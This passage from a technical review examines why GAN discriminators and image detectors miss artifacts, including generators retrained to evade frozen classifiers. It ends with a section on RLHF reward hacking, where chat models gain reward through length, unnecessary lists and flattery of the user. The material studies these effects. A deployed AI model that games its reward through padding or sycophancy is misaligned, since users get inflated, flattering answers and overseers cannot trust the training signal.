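The dog images improved most by the detector's measure but got much worse by FID. Fine-tuning removed the upturn in their spectrum mainly by changing the backgrounds, and the pictures looked worse. The faces still looked good, but they still had the upturn.

Schwarz and colleagues conclude that existing designs have to trade image quality against a correct spectrum. Photographs have both, so the conflict isn't inherent to images. The averaged spectrum is probably much of the problem, because it measures the total amount of detail at each frequency but not where the detail is. Very different pictures can therefore have the same averaged spectrum, and a generator can correct the total by adding texture to a background where it doesn't belong.

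A further test supports this explanation. In the experiment with adjustable pixels, Schwarz and colleagues gave the second discriminator the full Fourier transform, which retains the positions. The typical error on faces fell from 3–5% of the brightness range to 0.5% or less. However, this discriminator was a fully connected network, which is practical only for small pictures. A convolutional version would scale to larger pictures, but it lost the advantage.

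FID may also exaggerate the conflict. Chen and colleagues point out that the network used to compute it loses high frequencies too. FID may therefore improve little when faint detail is corrected, while it still worsens when the background is spoiled.

Chen and colleagues' method avoids degrading the images. Their spectral classifier sends no gradient to the generator, and only gives images with a poor spectrum more weight in ordinary training. This improved StyleGAN's FID on faces from 4.40 to 4.06. But the extra weight doesn't make the discriminator more sensitive to faint patterns. When Schwarz and colleagues tried the method on a small GAN, the detector's accuracy on faces was 73% with the method and 72% without it. On cats, the method lowered the detector's accuracy from 88% to 77%, while the spectral discriminator lowered it to 62%.

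### Traces in current image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Many of them work on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the code into a picture. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress pictures and restore them. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that developers train the autoencoder partly against a discriminator that judges small patches. The pictures therefore come from a decoder trained against a discriminator, even when the diffusion model itself was trained without one.

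Generated images still contain regular patterns. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) filtered out most of the visible content in images from a range of generators, averaged their spectra, and found peaks for every generator. These peaks usually correspond to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Passing a photograph through a generator's autoencoder alone leaves similar artifacts.

The traces can also identify the decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests how much a picture changes when it goes through an autoencoder again. A picture changes very little if it came from that autoencoder's decoder, while a photograph changes more. With the exact decoder, the test caught 94% to 100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false-alarm rate. With nearly identical decoders, it caught 7% to 42%. A classifier given only the original picture, without the second pass, also did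 well on another set of images, so the evidence is in the picture itself. Mildly blurring the picture, or resizing and saving it again, lowered the detection rate of such classifiers by 19 to 27 percentage points, so much of the evidence seems to be in faint detail.

None of this shows how the decoder's discriminator scored the traces. The discriminator may have missed them, or the decoder may have been unable to remove them. Diffusion models also make errors of their own that a critic of the decoder couldn't correct. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) reports discrepancies at low and middle frequencies that build up throughout the diffusion process.

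Some models trained directly against a discriminator still produce visible grids. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution*, adapted two recent image generators, FLUX.2 and Z-Image, to sharpen low-resolution pictures in a single step. These generators process a picture as a grid of patches, and the single step produced grid-like artifacts. The researchers argue that a discriminator of the same type would compress each patch and lose the pattern inside it, so they used a convolutional discriminator. Clear periodic artifacts remained. Adding a loss that compared the output's frequencies with those of the correct high-resolution picture suppressed most of them. As in Schwarz and colleagues' tests, the generator could largely avoid the pattern once the loss penalized it. The argument about patches is less certain,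 because training collapsed when the researchers tried a discriminator of the same type as the generator.

Adversarial training can also repair fine detail. Lin and colleagues worked with diffusion models that produce pixels directly, including DeCo, which made pictures that were too soft. Their power fell with spatial frequency f as 1/f^2.59, compared with 1/f^2.19 for photographs. Further training with a discriminator brought the exponent to 2.24 and improved FID from 33.3 to 28.6. Sharpening the original pictures until their spectrum matched improved FID only to 32.3.

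Discriminators that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch left FID between 32.5 and 33.5, while those built on large pretrained vision networks lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0. DeCo's fault was also a broad lack of detail, which may be easier for a critic to detect than a faint pattern at one frequency. The exponent describes the slope of the whole curve, so a narrow peak could remain without changing it much.

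The same extra training failed on two models that use a decoder. In one model's pictures, high frequencies made up 2.2% of the power before the training and 2.3% after it. In the other's, their share fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. Lin and colleagues had kept the decoders fixed, and when they tested one of them, changes to its input code affected fine detail 3.5 to 11 times less than equal changes to pixels would have. The critic could reward more detail, but the diffusion model had little means of producing it. That decoder also softens real photographs, which lost more than a third of their high-frequency power when they were compressed and restored.

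## Missing variety and the limited capacity of discriminators

A generator can also go wrong by leaving things out. Suppose 10% of real photographs of churches include people, and no generated ones do. The absence of people is then a systematic artifact, because it occurs in 100% of generated pictures instead of 90%. But no single picture is wrong, since most real photographs have no people in them either.

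Even an ideal discriminator would hardly penalize such a picture. If the two sets match in every other respect, a picture without people scores 0.90 / (0.90 + 1.00), or 0.474, instead of 0.5. A convincing picture with people would score 1, so the generator would gain from learning to draw them. But its first attempts will probably look unlike any real person and score close to zero. A generator that improves in small steps may therefore do better by leaving people out.

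### Objects that generators leave out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured such omissions in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. They used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, to compare 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 photographs. WGAN-GP, an early GAN, produced too few beds, curtains and cushions in its bedrooms. StyleGAN got these about right but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN's churches lacked people, cars and fences.

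These counts can't show whether an object is absent or drawn too badly for the segmentation network to recognize. The researchers therefore took photographs that included people and searched for the closest pictures that Progressive GAN could produce. Searching over the generator's input works poorly in such a deep network, so they searched over the values in a middle layer instead. The layers after that point can produce any picture the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the generator. The search reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, which suggests that its failures on photographs were mostly due to the generator's limits.

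In the closest pictures, large human figures were missing rather than distorted, and the parallel bars of a fence were missing too. Bau and colleagues conclude that a GAN can skip objects that are too hard to draw and still produce pictures of high average quality. That fits the incentive in the church example, but they didn't examine the discriminator's scores, so it's unclear whether those scores reflected the missing people.

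### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can miss a lack of variety. Let μ be the distribution of real images. Draw m images from it at random, and let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution of a generator that only ever outputs those m images, each equally often. The discriminator $D_v$ gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and v stands for its p adjustable parameters. In the simplest version of the theorem, the distance between the two distributions is the largest gap in average score that any setting of the parameters can produce:

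$$d(\mu, \hat\mu) = \max_v \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[D_v(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat\mu}[D_v(x)] \right|$$

The theorem states that for some constant c, if

$$m \ge \frac{c\, p \log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

then this distance is at most ε, with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-p}$ over the draw of the m images. L limits how sensitive the scores are to the parameters: moving v by a distance δ changes any score by at most Lδ. The theorem also assumes that v lies within a ball of radius 1. A more general version covers other training objectives and adds constants for their range and steepness.

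The proof starts with a single, fixed discriminator. Its average score on m random images is probably close to its average over all real images, and the chance of a difference larger than ε/4 shrinks exponentially as ε²m grows. There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but two with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores. The proof therefore only needs to check a finite set of parameter settings, spaced so that every possible setting is within ε/(8L) of one in the set. The logarithm of the number of settings needed is at most about p log(Lp/ε). Once ε²m is a large enough multiple of that, the two averages probably differ by at most ε/4 for every discriminator in the set. Any other discriminator has a neighbor in the set whose scores are within ε/8 of its own, so its two averages differ by at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8, or ε/2.

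Researchers used a discriminator with 273,000 parameters in a small face generator. With ε at 0.1 and both c and L set to 1, log(p/ε) is 14.8 and m is about 400 million. If a generator only repeated 400 million randomly chosen photographs, no discriminator of this size could give real images an average score more than 0.1 higher than the generator's images. For a discriminator with 88 million parameters, m would be about 180 billion. These figures are rough because the theorem doesn't specify c. L can be very large in a deep network, but it matters less because it is inside the logarithm. Raising L to 1,000 would increase the 400 million to about 590 million.

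A discriminator of unlimited size could check each picture against the list of 400 million and reject every match. More training photographs wouldn't help the limited discriminator, since the bound depends on its number of parameters.

The theorem gives a number of images that is enough for a generator to avoid detection by every discriminator of a certain size. It doesn't show that a discriminator would detect a generator with fewer images, or that training leads to a generator of this kind. It also doesn't explain the missing people, because it is about generators that repeat images, and a generator can do that without leaving out any kind of object. In a random sample of 400 million church photographs, about 10% would include people, as in the full distribution. If none did, a fairly small network that recognizes people could detect the difference.

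### Estimating how many different images a generator produces

Whether real generators repeat themselves is hard to check by eye, because nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is over 50%, even though there are 366 possible dates. In the same way, a generator with N equally likely images will probably repeat one within a batch of roughly √N. The chance of a repeat among s images is about

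$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

Two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and then judged those pairs by eye.

Arora and Zhang tested DCGAN, an early image generator, after training it on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of 400 generated faces contained a near-duplicate. They took 400², or 160,000, as an upper estimate of the number of different faces, and the formula gives about 115,000. The duplicated faces differed from the nearest training photographs, so the generator wasn't just copying. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests up to a million different faces. A generator of small pictures in ten categories showed much less variety in some of them. For cars and frogs, duplicates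 were as common in batches of only 50, which suggests about 2,500 different pictures per category, fewer than the 6,000 photographs per category in the dataset.

The test can mislead if a generator produces one image very often but is otherwise varied. Something similar happened with bedrooms, where 43 of 900 DCGAN pictures contained the same noise pattern. The five most similar pairs all had it, and the most similar pairs without it didn't look alike. Arora and Zhang attribute the pattern to underfitting. An ideal discriminator would score such pictures near zero, but this conspicuous artifact survived training.

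If limited capacity causes the repetition, a larger discriminator should increase variety. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of increasing size and found that the estimated number of different faces grew roughly in proportion to the size, then leveled off. They called this a crude first test. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test on the same photographs with four sizes of discriminator, the largest about 25 times the smallest. From smallest to largest, the chance of a near-duplicate among 1,024 faces was 100%, 42%, 86% and 65%. The smallest discriminator produced the least variety, so too little capacity may well reduce variety, but further increases in size didn't reliably help.

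The smallest of these is the discriminator with 273,000 parameters from the example above. Its generator repeated itself so often that it probably had well under a million different faces, compared with the 400 million in the calculation. The unknown constant c makes this comparison loose, but the gap is large enough that a discriminator of the same size might have detected the lack of variety with better training.

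### BigGAN's discriminator on new photographs

BigGAN's discriminator was much larger, with 88 million parameters, and had a different problem. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The discriminator classified more than 98% of its training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of ImageNet's validation photographs, which were not used in training.

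Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator memorized the training photographs. They don't consider this a failure, because the discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful training signal, which doesn't explicitly require generalizing.

In a LessWrong discussion with the writer gwern, another user objected that pure memorization would not produce a result near 50%. A discriminator that accepted only the photographs it had memorized would reject all new ones and score near 0%, while one that had learned what real photographs look like would score near 100%. The user took the result to mean that the discriminator behaves arbitrarily on anything other than its training photographs and the generator's output. In reply, gwern suggested that it learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph, so a new photograph could pass if it happened to fall inside one of these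 regions.

A result of 50–55% is also further from chance than it seems. All the validation pictures are real, so the figure is the share of new photographs that the discriminator accepts, meaning that it classifies them as real. This should be compared with the share of generated pictures that it accepts, which was probably close to zero because the discriminator's loss approached zero during training. If it accepted 52% of new photographs and 2% of generated pictures, it would be right 75% of the time on an equal mix. It would then have learned something general about the difference between real and generated pictures, although much less than its training accuracy suggests.

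*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) tracked the same process over time in StyleGAN2. As the discriminator overfitted, its scores for new photographs moved toward its scores for generated pictures, as memorization predicts. BigGAN's discriminator may have been partway through the same change. However, Brock and colleagues got 50–55% with every method they tried for restraining the discriminator, which would be an odd coincidence if the figure were still falling toward zero.

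A discriminator that recognizes its training photographs can tell them from generated pictures without learning what is wrong with the generated ones. Karras and colleagues found that their overfitted discriminator relied on only a handful of features, so the generator could produce pictures that were otherwise nonsensical. Too much capacity for the amount of data can therefore let artifacts go unpenalized, just as too little can. Simply reducing the capacity isn't a good remedy, though. When Brock and colleagues tried a smaller discriminator, BigGAN's results got worse.

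Karras and colleagues instead randomly shifted, rotated and recolored both real and generated pictures before passing them to the discriminator. This stopped the overfitting, and a few thousand training photographs were often enough for good results. But such changes can also prevent the discriminator from detecting some errors. When the researchers rotated every picture by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator could not tell which way up a photograph should be, and the generator settled on an orientation at random. When they rotated fewer than about 85% of pictures, the generated ones came out the right way up.

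They also tested an earlier method that trains the discriminator to give the same score to a picture and a shifted copy of it. The generator then produced shifted faces, so the average of 10,000 of them was blurred. In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the discriminator could not detect or had been trained to ignore, and the matching artifact appeared in the generator's output. These results are more direct evidence that blind spots cause artifacts than the StyleGAN blobs or the errors in fine detail.

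### Letting the discriminator compare pictures

A discriminator that receives one picture at a time has no direct evidence that the pictures are too similar. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes how this can lead to collapse, in which a generator produces the same picture every time. When the generator's pictures are already similar, the discriminator's gradients push them all in the same direction, and nothing pushes them apart. Once they are identical, the discriminator learns to reject that one picture. The generator then moves to another, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

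Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, adds a layer to the discriminator that compares the pictures in a batch. For each picture $x_i$, the layer computes several short lists of numbers, $M_{i,b}$, where b is the number of the list. It then adds up how similar each list is to the corresponding lists for the other pictures:

$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j \ne i} \exp\!\big(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1\big)$$

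The distance inside the exponential is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. An identical picture adds 1 to the total, and one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.05. In a batch of 64, the total is 63 if all the pictures are identical and about 3 if they are all 3 apart. The discriminator still scores each picture separately, but it now uses these totals as well.

Salimans and colleagues found that removing this layer from their GAN lowered its image-quality score more than removing the category labels from training did.

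Lin and colleagues use a simpler method called packing, in which the discriminator receives several pictures as one input and gives them a single score. This makes omissions much easier to detect. In the church example, 66% of real sets of four pictures contain no people, so an ideal discriminator would give a set without people a score of 0.40, compared with 0.474 for a single picture. Only about 0.1% of real sets of 64 contain no people, so the score falls to 0.001.

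To test packing, Lin and colleagues made pictures of three handwritten digits each, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many combinations the generator produced. The table shows averages from two experiments, one with large networks and one with much smaller ones.

| Discriminator | Large networks | Small networks, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Small networks, discriminator half the generator's size |
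|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| With minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| With packing, two pictures at a time | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |

In the large networks, the standard discriminator had 4.31 million parameters. Packing four pictures at a time added only about 14,000, so the gain came from the extra evidence rather than added capacity. Minibatch discrimination raised the count to 48 million and made the result worse. In the small networks, capacity also mattered, since a larger standard discriminator raised the number of combinations from 79 to 488.

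Packing also reduced repetition in faces. With the same four discriminator sizes as before, the chance of a near-duplicate among 1,024 faces fell to 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%. These discriminators received only two pictures at a time. If a generator has 100,000 equally likely faces, only one pair in 100,000 is a duplicate, so the discriminators probably responded to broader similarities between faces.

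Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, also had poor results with minibatch discrimination. In short training runs, it raised the measured distance between generated and real pictures from 8.07 to 9.84 for faces and from 6.54 to 8.43 for bedrooms. They replaced it with a layer that measures how much each feature varies across the batch and averages the results into one number. This brought the distances down to 7.04 and 6.48.

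Progressive GAN, whose church images lacked people, cars and fences, was trained with this simpler layer. A single number can indicate that the pictures in a batch are too similar overall, but it can't show which objects are missing.

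## Generators retrained to fool fresh detectors

The cases so far leave open whether a generator could get rid of the artifacts that its discriminator misses. One test is to train a separate classifier on the finished generator's pictures, then retrain the generator to fool that classifier too. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) did one round of this with Progressive GAN in *What makes fake images detectable?* They kept the classifier's weights fixed while the generator learned to fool it, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. But a new classifier, trained on the retrained generator's pictures, regained the lost accuracy, relying less on the background and more on facial features.

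Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, continued this for five rounds, using many generators in each. Theirs is the most direct test of which artifacts remain in a generator's output after it trains against a discriminator.

### Five rounds of generators and classifiers

In the first round, Pathak and Dufour trained a pool of StyleGAN2 generators on 56,000 photographs of faces at 256×256 resolution. The generators differed only in their random starting weights, and each had its own discriminator. The researchers then froze the generators and trained new classifiers to distinguish generated pictures from photographs.

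Each classifier was trained on images from 15 generators. Classifiers trained on only one or a few generators were unreliable on the others, so the artifacts must vary somewhat from run to run. With 15, the classifiers became very accurate, even on generators not used in training.

In the second round, new generators started from scratch and had to fool both their own discriminator D and a frozen first-round classifier C. Both D and C output the probability that a picture is real. From the third round on, the loss included one classifier from every earlier round, so Pathak and Dufour call it the "fool-all" loss. In round i, the generator G minimizes

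$$-\log D(G(z)) \;-\; \phi \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \log C_j(G(z))$$

The weight φ was only 0.001, so each classifier counted for a thousandth as much as the discriminator.

The table shows the share of generated pictures that the classifiers detected. All the classifiers here are ResNet-50s, a standard image network. The researchers tested them on generators that were not used to train them and whose loss used different classifiers.

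| | Round 1 generators | Round 2 generators | Round 3 generators | Round 4 generators | Round 5 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 classifiers | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 2 classifiers | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 3 classifiers | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 4 classifiers | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 5 classifiers | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
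| FID of the generators | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

First-round classifiers detected 99.3% of pictures from first-round generators but only 2.8% from second-round ones. The second-round generators learned to fool the classifiers early in training, needed no extra training time, and had practically the same FID. They could therefore avoid the artifacts with no measurable loss, but their discriminators had not made them do so. StyleGAN's generator, by contrast, seemed to depend on its blobs.

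The discriminators weren't too small. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists 24.0 million parameters for StyleGAN2's discriminator at this resolution, and a ResNet-50 has 23.5 million. A shortage of photographs doesn't explain the failure either, because the classifiers learned from the same 56,000 as the discriminators and still classified at least 95% of new photographs correctly.

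Two explanations remain. The discriminator's architecture may be poorly suited to detecting these artifacts, or the problem may come from training it alongside a generator that keeps changing, whereas the classifiers could train on a fixed set of pictures until they stopped improving. Training a fresh copy of StyleGAN2's own discriminator on frozen generators would help distinguish between these explanations, but Pathak and Dufour didn't run this test.

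### Where the new artifacts come from

Second-round classifiers detected 99.6% of second-round pictures but almost none from the first round. The second-round generators must have been producing something new, because classifiers relying on old faults that the first-round classifiers had overlooked would have detected first-round pictures too.

It is less certain that the old artifacts were gone. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) studied a detector trained on Progressive GAN's pictures. It classified 99% of photographs correctly but detected only 3% to 5% of pictures from three newer kinds of generator. They concluded that it had learned to recognize the GAN's particular pattern and treated everything else as real. A second-round classifier that worked this way would ignore any old artifacts that remained, because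 the new pattern would be enough to identify the pictures.

The new pattern might itself fool the old classifiers. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can mislead image classifiers without removing the evidence they normally use. Pathak and Dufour mention such attacks but leave them out of their study. They also don't describe what any of the artifacts look like, so readers can't check by eye whether the old ones disappeared.

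The replacement was less complete in later rounds. Fourth-round classifiers detected 86.8% of second-round pictures, so the two rounds probably shared some artifacts, even though the fourth-round generators fooled the second-round classifiers. Pathak and Dufour found no clear pattern in these overlaps, but the overlaps were similar each time they repeated the experiment.

New artifacts also recurred across independent runs. The classifiers in each round detected most pictures from new generators, so they had not just memorized the quirks of the 15 generators they were trained on. Pathak and Dufour therefore suggest that generators have an "artifact preference", meaning that if training rules out one set of artifacts, they mostly move to the same next set. In a supplementary experiment, they added a first-round classifier to the loss and continued training a finished first-round generator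 instead of starting from scratch. Other first-round classifiers soon failed to detect its pictures and a second-round classifier began to detect them, so the generator had moved to the second round's artifacts.

The frozen classifiers may partly explain this agreement. The loss formula suggests that all generators in a round trained against the same classifiers, which could have pushed them toward the same pattern. In that case, the order of the artifacts would depend on the classifiers as well as the generator.

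By the fifth round, new classifiers detected only 85.8% of pictures from new generators, and their accuracy varied more. Pathak and Dufour think the generators were starting to differ from one another, but the generators might instead have been producing fewer detectable artifacts. Testing a classifier on new pictures from the same generators it was trained on would help distinguish these explanations. Its accuracy should stay high if the artifacts had only become more varied.

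The constant FID is weak evidence that the new artifacts were no worse than the old ones, because FID isn't very sensitive to faint detail. The values are also unusually high. Huang and colleagues report an FID of 3.78 for StyleGAN2 on the same face dataset at the same resolution. Pathak and Dufour don't explain the difference, so their figures are useful only for comparing rounds.

### Old artifacts that return

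The fool-all loss makes it hard for an old artifact to come back, because a classifier that detects it stays in the loss. Pathak and Dufour also tried a "memoryless" loss, which includes only the classifier from the previous round:

$$-\log D(G(z)) \;-\; \phi \log C_{i-1}(G(z))$$

The new generators fooled the previous round's classifiers, but classifiers from two rounds earlier readily detected them. The generators were therefore alternating between two groups of artifacts, with third-round artifacts resembling those of the first round and fourth-round artifacts resembling those of the second.

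Ordinary GAN training can also go in circles. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with the Dirac-GAN, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number θ, its only parameter. The discriminator scores any number x as ψx, where ψ is its only parameter. Here a higher score means "more likely real", which reverses the sign in the paper. Training should end with both θ and ψ at 0.

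The generator tries to raise its score, ψθ, so it moves θ in the direction of ψ. The discriminator tries to lower that score, so it moves ψ in the direction of −θ. The real sample always scores 0 and has no influence. With very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -g\,\theta$$

where g is a positive number that is the same in both equations and equals ½ at the optimum. The squared distance from the optimum then changes at the rate

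$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = 2g\,\theta\psi - 2g\,\psi\theta = 0$$

The distance never shrinks, so θ and ψ go around the optimum in a circle.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The generated number is too high, so the discriminator makes ψ negative, which gives lower numbers a higher score. The generator moves down. When θ reaches 0, its output is perfect, but ψ is now −1 and lower numbers still score higher, so the generator continues to −1. By then ψ has returned to 0. It then becomes positive and pushes the generator back up. Each correction lasts too long and causes the opposite error.

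Real training takes larger steps. If both networks update at the same time with step size h, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h²g², and the circle becomes an outward spiral. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles when the networks updated alternately.

A penalty on the steepness of the discriminator's scores can stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of (γ/2)ψ² adds −γψ to the rate of change of ψ. The squared distance from the optimum then changes at a rate of −2γψ², which is negative whenever ψ isn't zero, and training spirals in. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a similar penalty, applied around real samples, makes larger GANs converge under certain conditions if they start close enough to the optimum.

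According to Huang and colleagues, the StyleGAN series uses this penalty, so cycling of this kind may have little effect on StyleGAN2. But in their small GAN for pictures of three handwritten digits, training broke down with this penalty alone and became stable only when they also penalized steep changes in the score around generated pictures.

The memoryless experiment used frozen classifiers and fully trained generators, so a closer comparison is a game in which each side gives its best response to the other's last move. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) works through an example that amounts to imitating a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. If the current discriminator scores heads higher than tails, the generator's best response is to produce only heads. The next discriminator then scores tails higher, so the next generator produces only tails, and the cycle repeats forever.

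Ge and colleagues' remedy has each network respond to the average of all its past opponents. Each generator still produces only heads or only tails, but the average over all of them approaches 25% heads. The fool-all loss applies this idea only to the generators, because each round's classifiers still train only on that round's pictures. Face generators also have many more options than heads or tails, so a generator that can't return to an old artifact can find a new one.

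A discriminator can also keep training on old outputs. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. They worried that a discriminator trained only on the latest pictures would stop recognizing earlier artifacts, which could then return, so they took half of the altered pictures in each discriminator batch from a store of earlier outputs.

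Without the store, the pictures had severe artifacts, especially around the corners of the eyes. A gaze estimator trained on these pictures had an average error of 12.2 degrees, compared with 7.8 degrees when the discriminator had used the store. This is good evidence that artifacts can survive ordinary adversarial training because the discriminator focuses on the latest outputs.

### Different classifiers detect different artifacts

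Pathak and Dufour repeated the second round with two other image networks, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. Inception-v3 has 21.8 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50, while MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. For each architecture, they trained ten generators, each to fool a different classifier, and tested the generators on classifiers they had not been trained to fool. The table shows the average share of generated pictures that these classifiers detected.

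| Classifiers used for testing | Generators trained to fool a ResNet-50 | Generators trained to fool an Inception-v3 | Generators trained to fool a MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

Generators that had learned to fool one ResNet-50 also fooled other ResNet-50s, but Inception-v3 classifiers still detected about half of their pictures. Generators trained to fool an Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50s even less often. The two architectures seem to rely on largely different artifacts despite their similar size. They do share some, since classifiers of every architecture were extremely accurate on pictures from ordinary StyleGAN2 generators.

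MobileNetV2 classifiers differed a lot from one another. When Pathak and Dufour tested ten of them in pairs, six formed a group. A generator trained to fool any one of the six also fooled the other five, which detected at most 22% of its pictures. But the six detected at least 98% of pictures from generators trained to fool either of two classifiers outside the group. Apparently the six had learned one set of artifacts and the other two a different set.

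Success against one detector sometimes carried over to another in only one direction. Generators that fooled a member of the group also fooled one classifier outside it, which detected only 6% to 17% of their pictures. A generator trained to fool that outside classifier was much less successful against the group, whose members detected 44% to 70% of its pictures. The outside classifier had probably learned only some of the artifacts that the group used. A generator reliably fooled unseen MobileNetV2s only if it had trained against several other MobileNetV2s at once.

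Pathak and Dufour attribute these differences partly to capacity. They think a large classifier learns most of the artifacts available to its architecture, while a small one learns only some. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on 19 datasets and tested detectors of several sizes. Larger detectors were more accurate, especially on the most varied datasets.

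Capacity can't be the whole explanation, however. If MobileNetV2 learned only some of the artifacts that ResNet-50 learns, generators that fool ResNet-50s should also fool MobileNetV2s. Yet MobileNetV2s detected 31% of those generators' pictures on average. A larger critic may therefore miss artifacts that a smaller one with a different design detects. The architecture of StyleGAN2's discriminator may likewise make some artifacts hard for it to learn, which could be one reason why independent generators share them.

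### Handwritten digits and newer image generators

Pathak and Dufour's main results come from one generator design and one collection of faces. They expect other GANs to behave the same way, but they got a different outcome in their only other experiment, which used DCGAN, an early image generator, to produce small pictures of handwritten digits.

A classifier trained on pictures from a single DCGAN generator also worked well on pictures from other generators. New generators trained with a frozen classifier in their loss didn't learn to fool held-out classifiers at any value of φ tried, from 0.00001 to 1,000,000. At high values, the generator fooled the classifier in its loss, presumably by exploiting that classifier's quirks, but its digits got worse and eventually became unusable.

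DCGAN may therefore have been unable to remove its artifacts. Aczel and colleagues report that diffusion models reproduce simple datasets almost perfectly, so digits aren't inherently too hard to imitate. One possible cause is that this DCGAN enlarges its pictures with transposed convolutions, which Odena and colleagues linked to checkerboards, but Pathak and Dufour didn't test this.

More recently, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, trained the diffusion image generator FLUX.1-dev to get higher scores from two frozen detectors, one for visible faults such as oily-looking skin and one for fainter traces. They then tested it with two evaluators not used in training. The average realism score from the chatbot model GPT-5, which was instructed to look for common visible faults, rose from 43.0 to 92.8 out of 100. The score from Effort, a specialized detector, rose only from 14.9 to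 31.7. The two scales may not be comparable, but the training seems to have removed many visible faults while leaving much of the evidence that Effort relies on.

The generator had not fully learned to fool the detectors it trained against, either. Its average score from the detector for fainter traces rose from 21.3 to only 37.9. Ye and colleagues stopped after one round and didn't train a new detector on the improved pictures, so it is unknown whether this generator also replaced its old artifacts with new ones.

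## Length, lists and flattery in chat models

The image discriminators discussed so far mostly penalized artifacts too weakly, but the reward models used to train chat models often give an answer a higher score for having them. Padding, unnecessary lists and praise for the user's question can all raise the score. A reward model must be able to detect a feature to score it higher, so limited capacity is an unlikely explanation.

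### How much of the reward comes from length

RLHF tends to make answers longer, which researchers at first mostly dismissed as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers with their upvotes, and RLCD contains chat replies that a language model wrote to be either helpful or unhelpful.

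To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, gains within bands made up only 2% of the total gain. This figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as the later ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers closer to their original length, the share was 15%.

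Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length. For WebGPT it is 156 tokens, so any answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and any answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The win rates in the table are how often language models, used in place of human judges, preferred an answer to one from the starting model.

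| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
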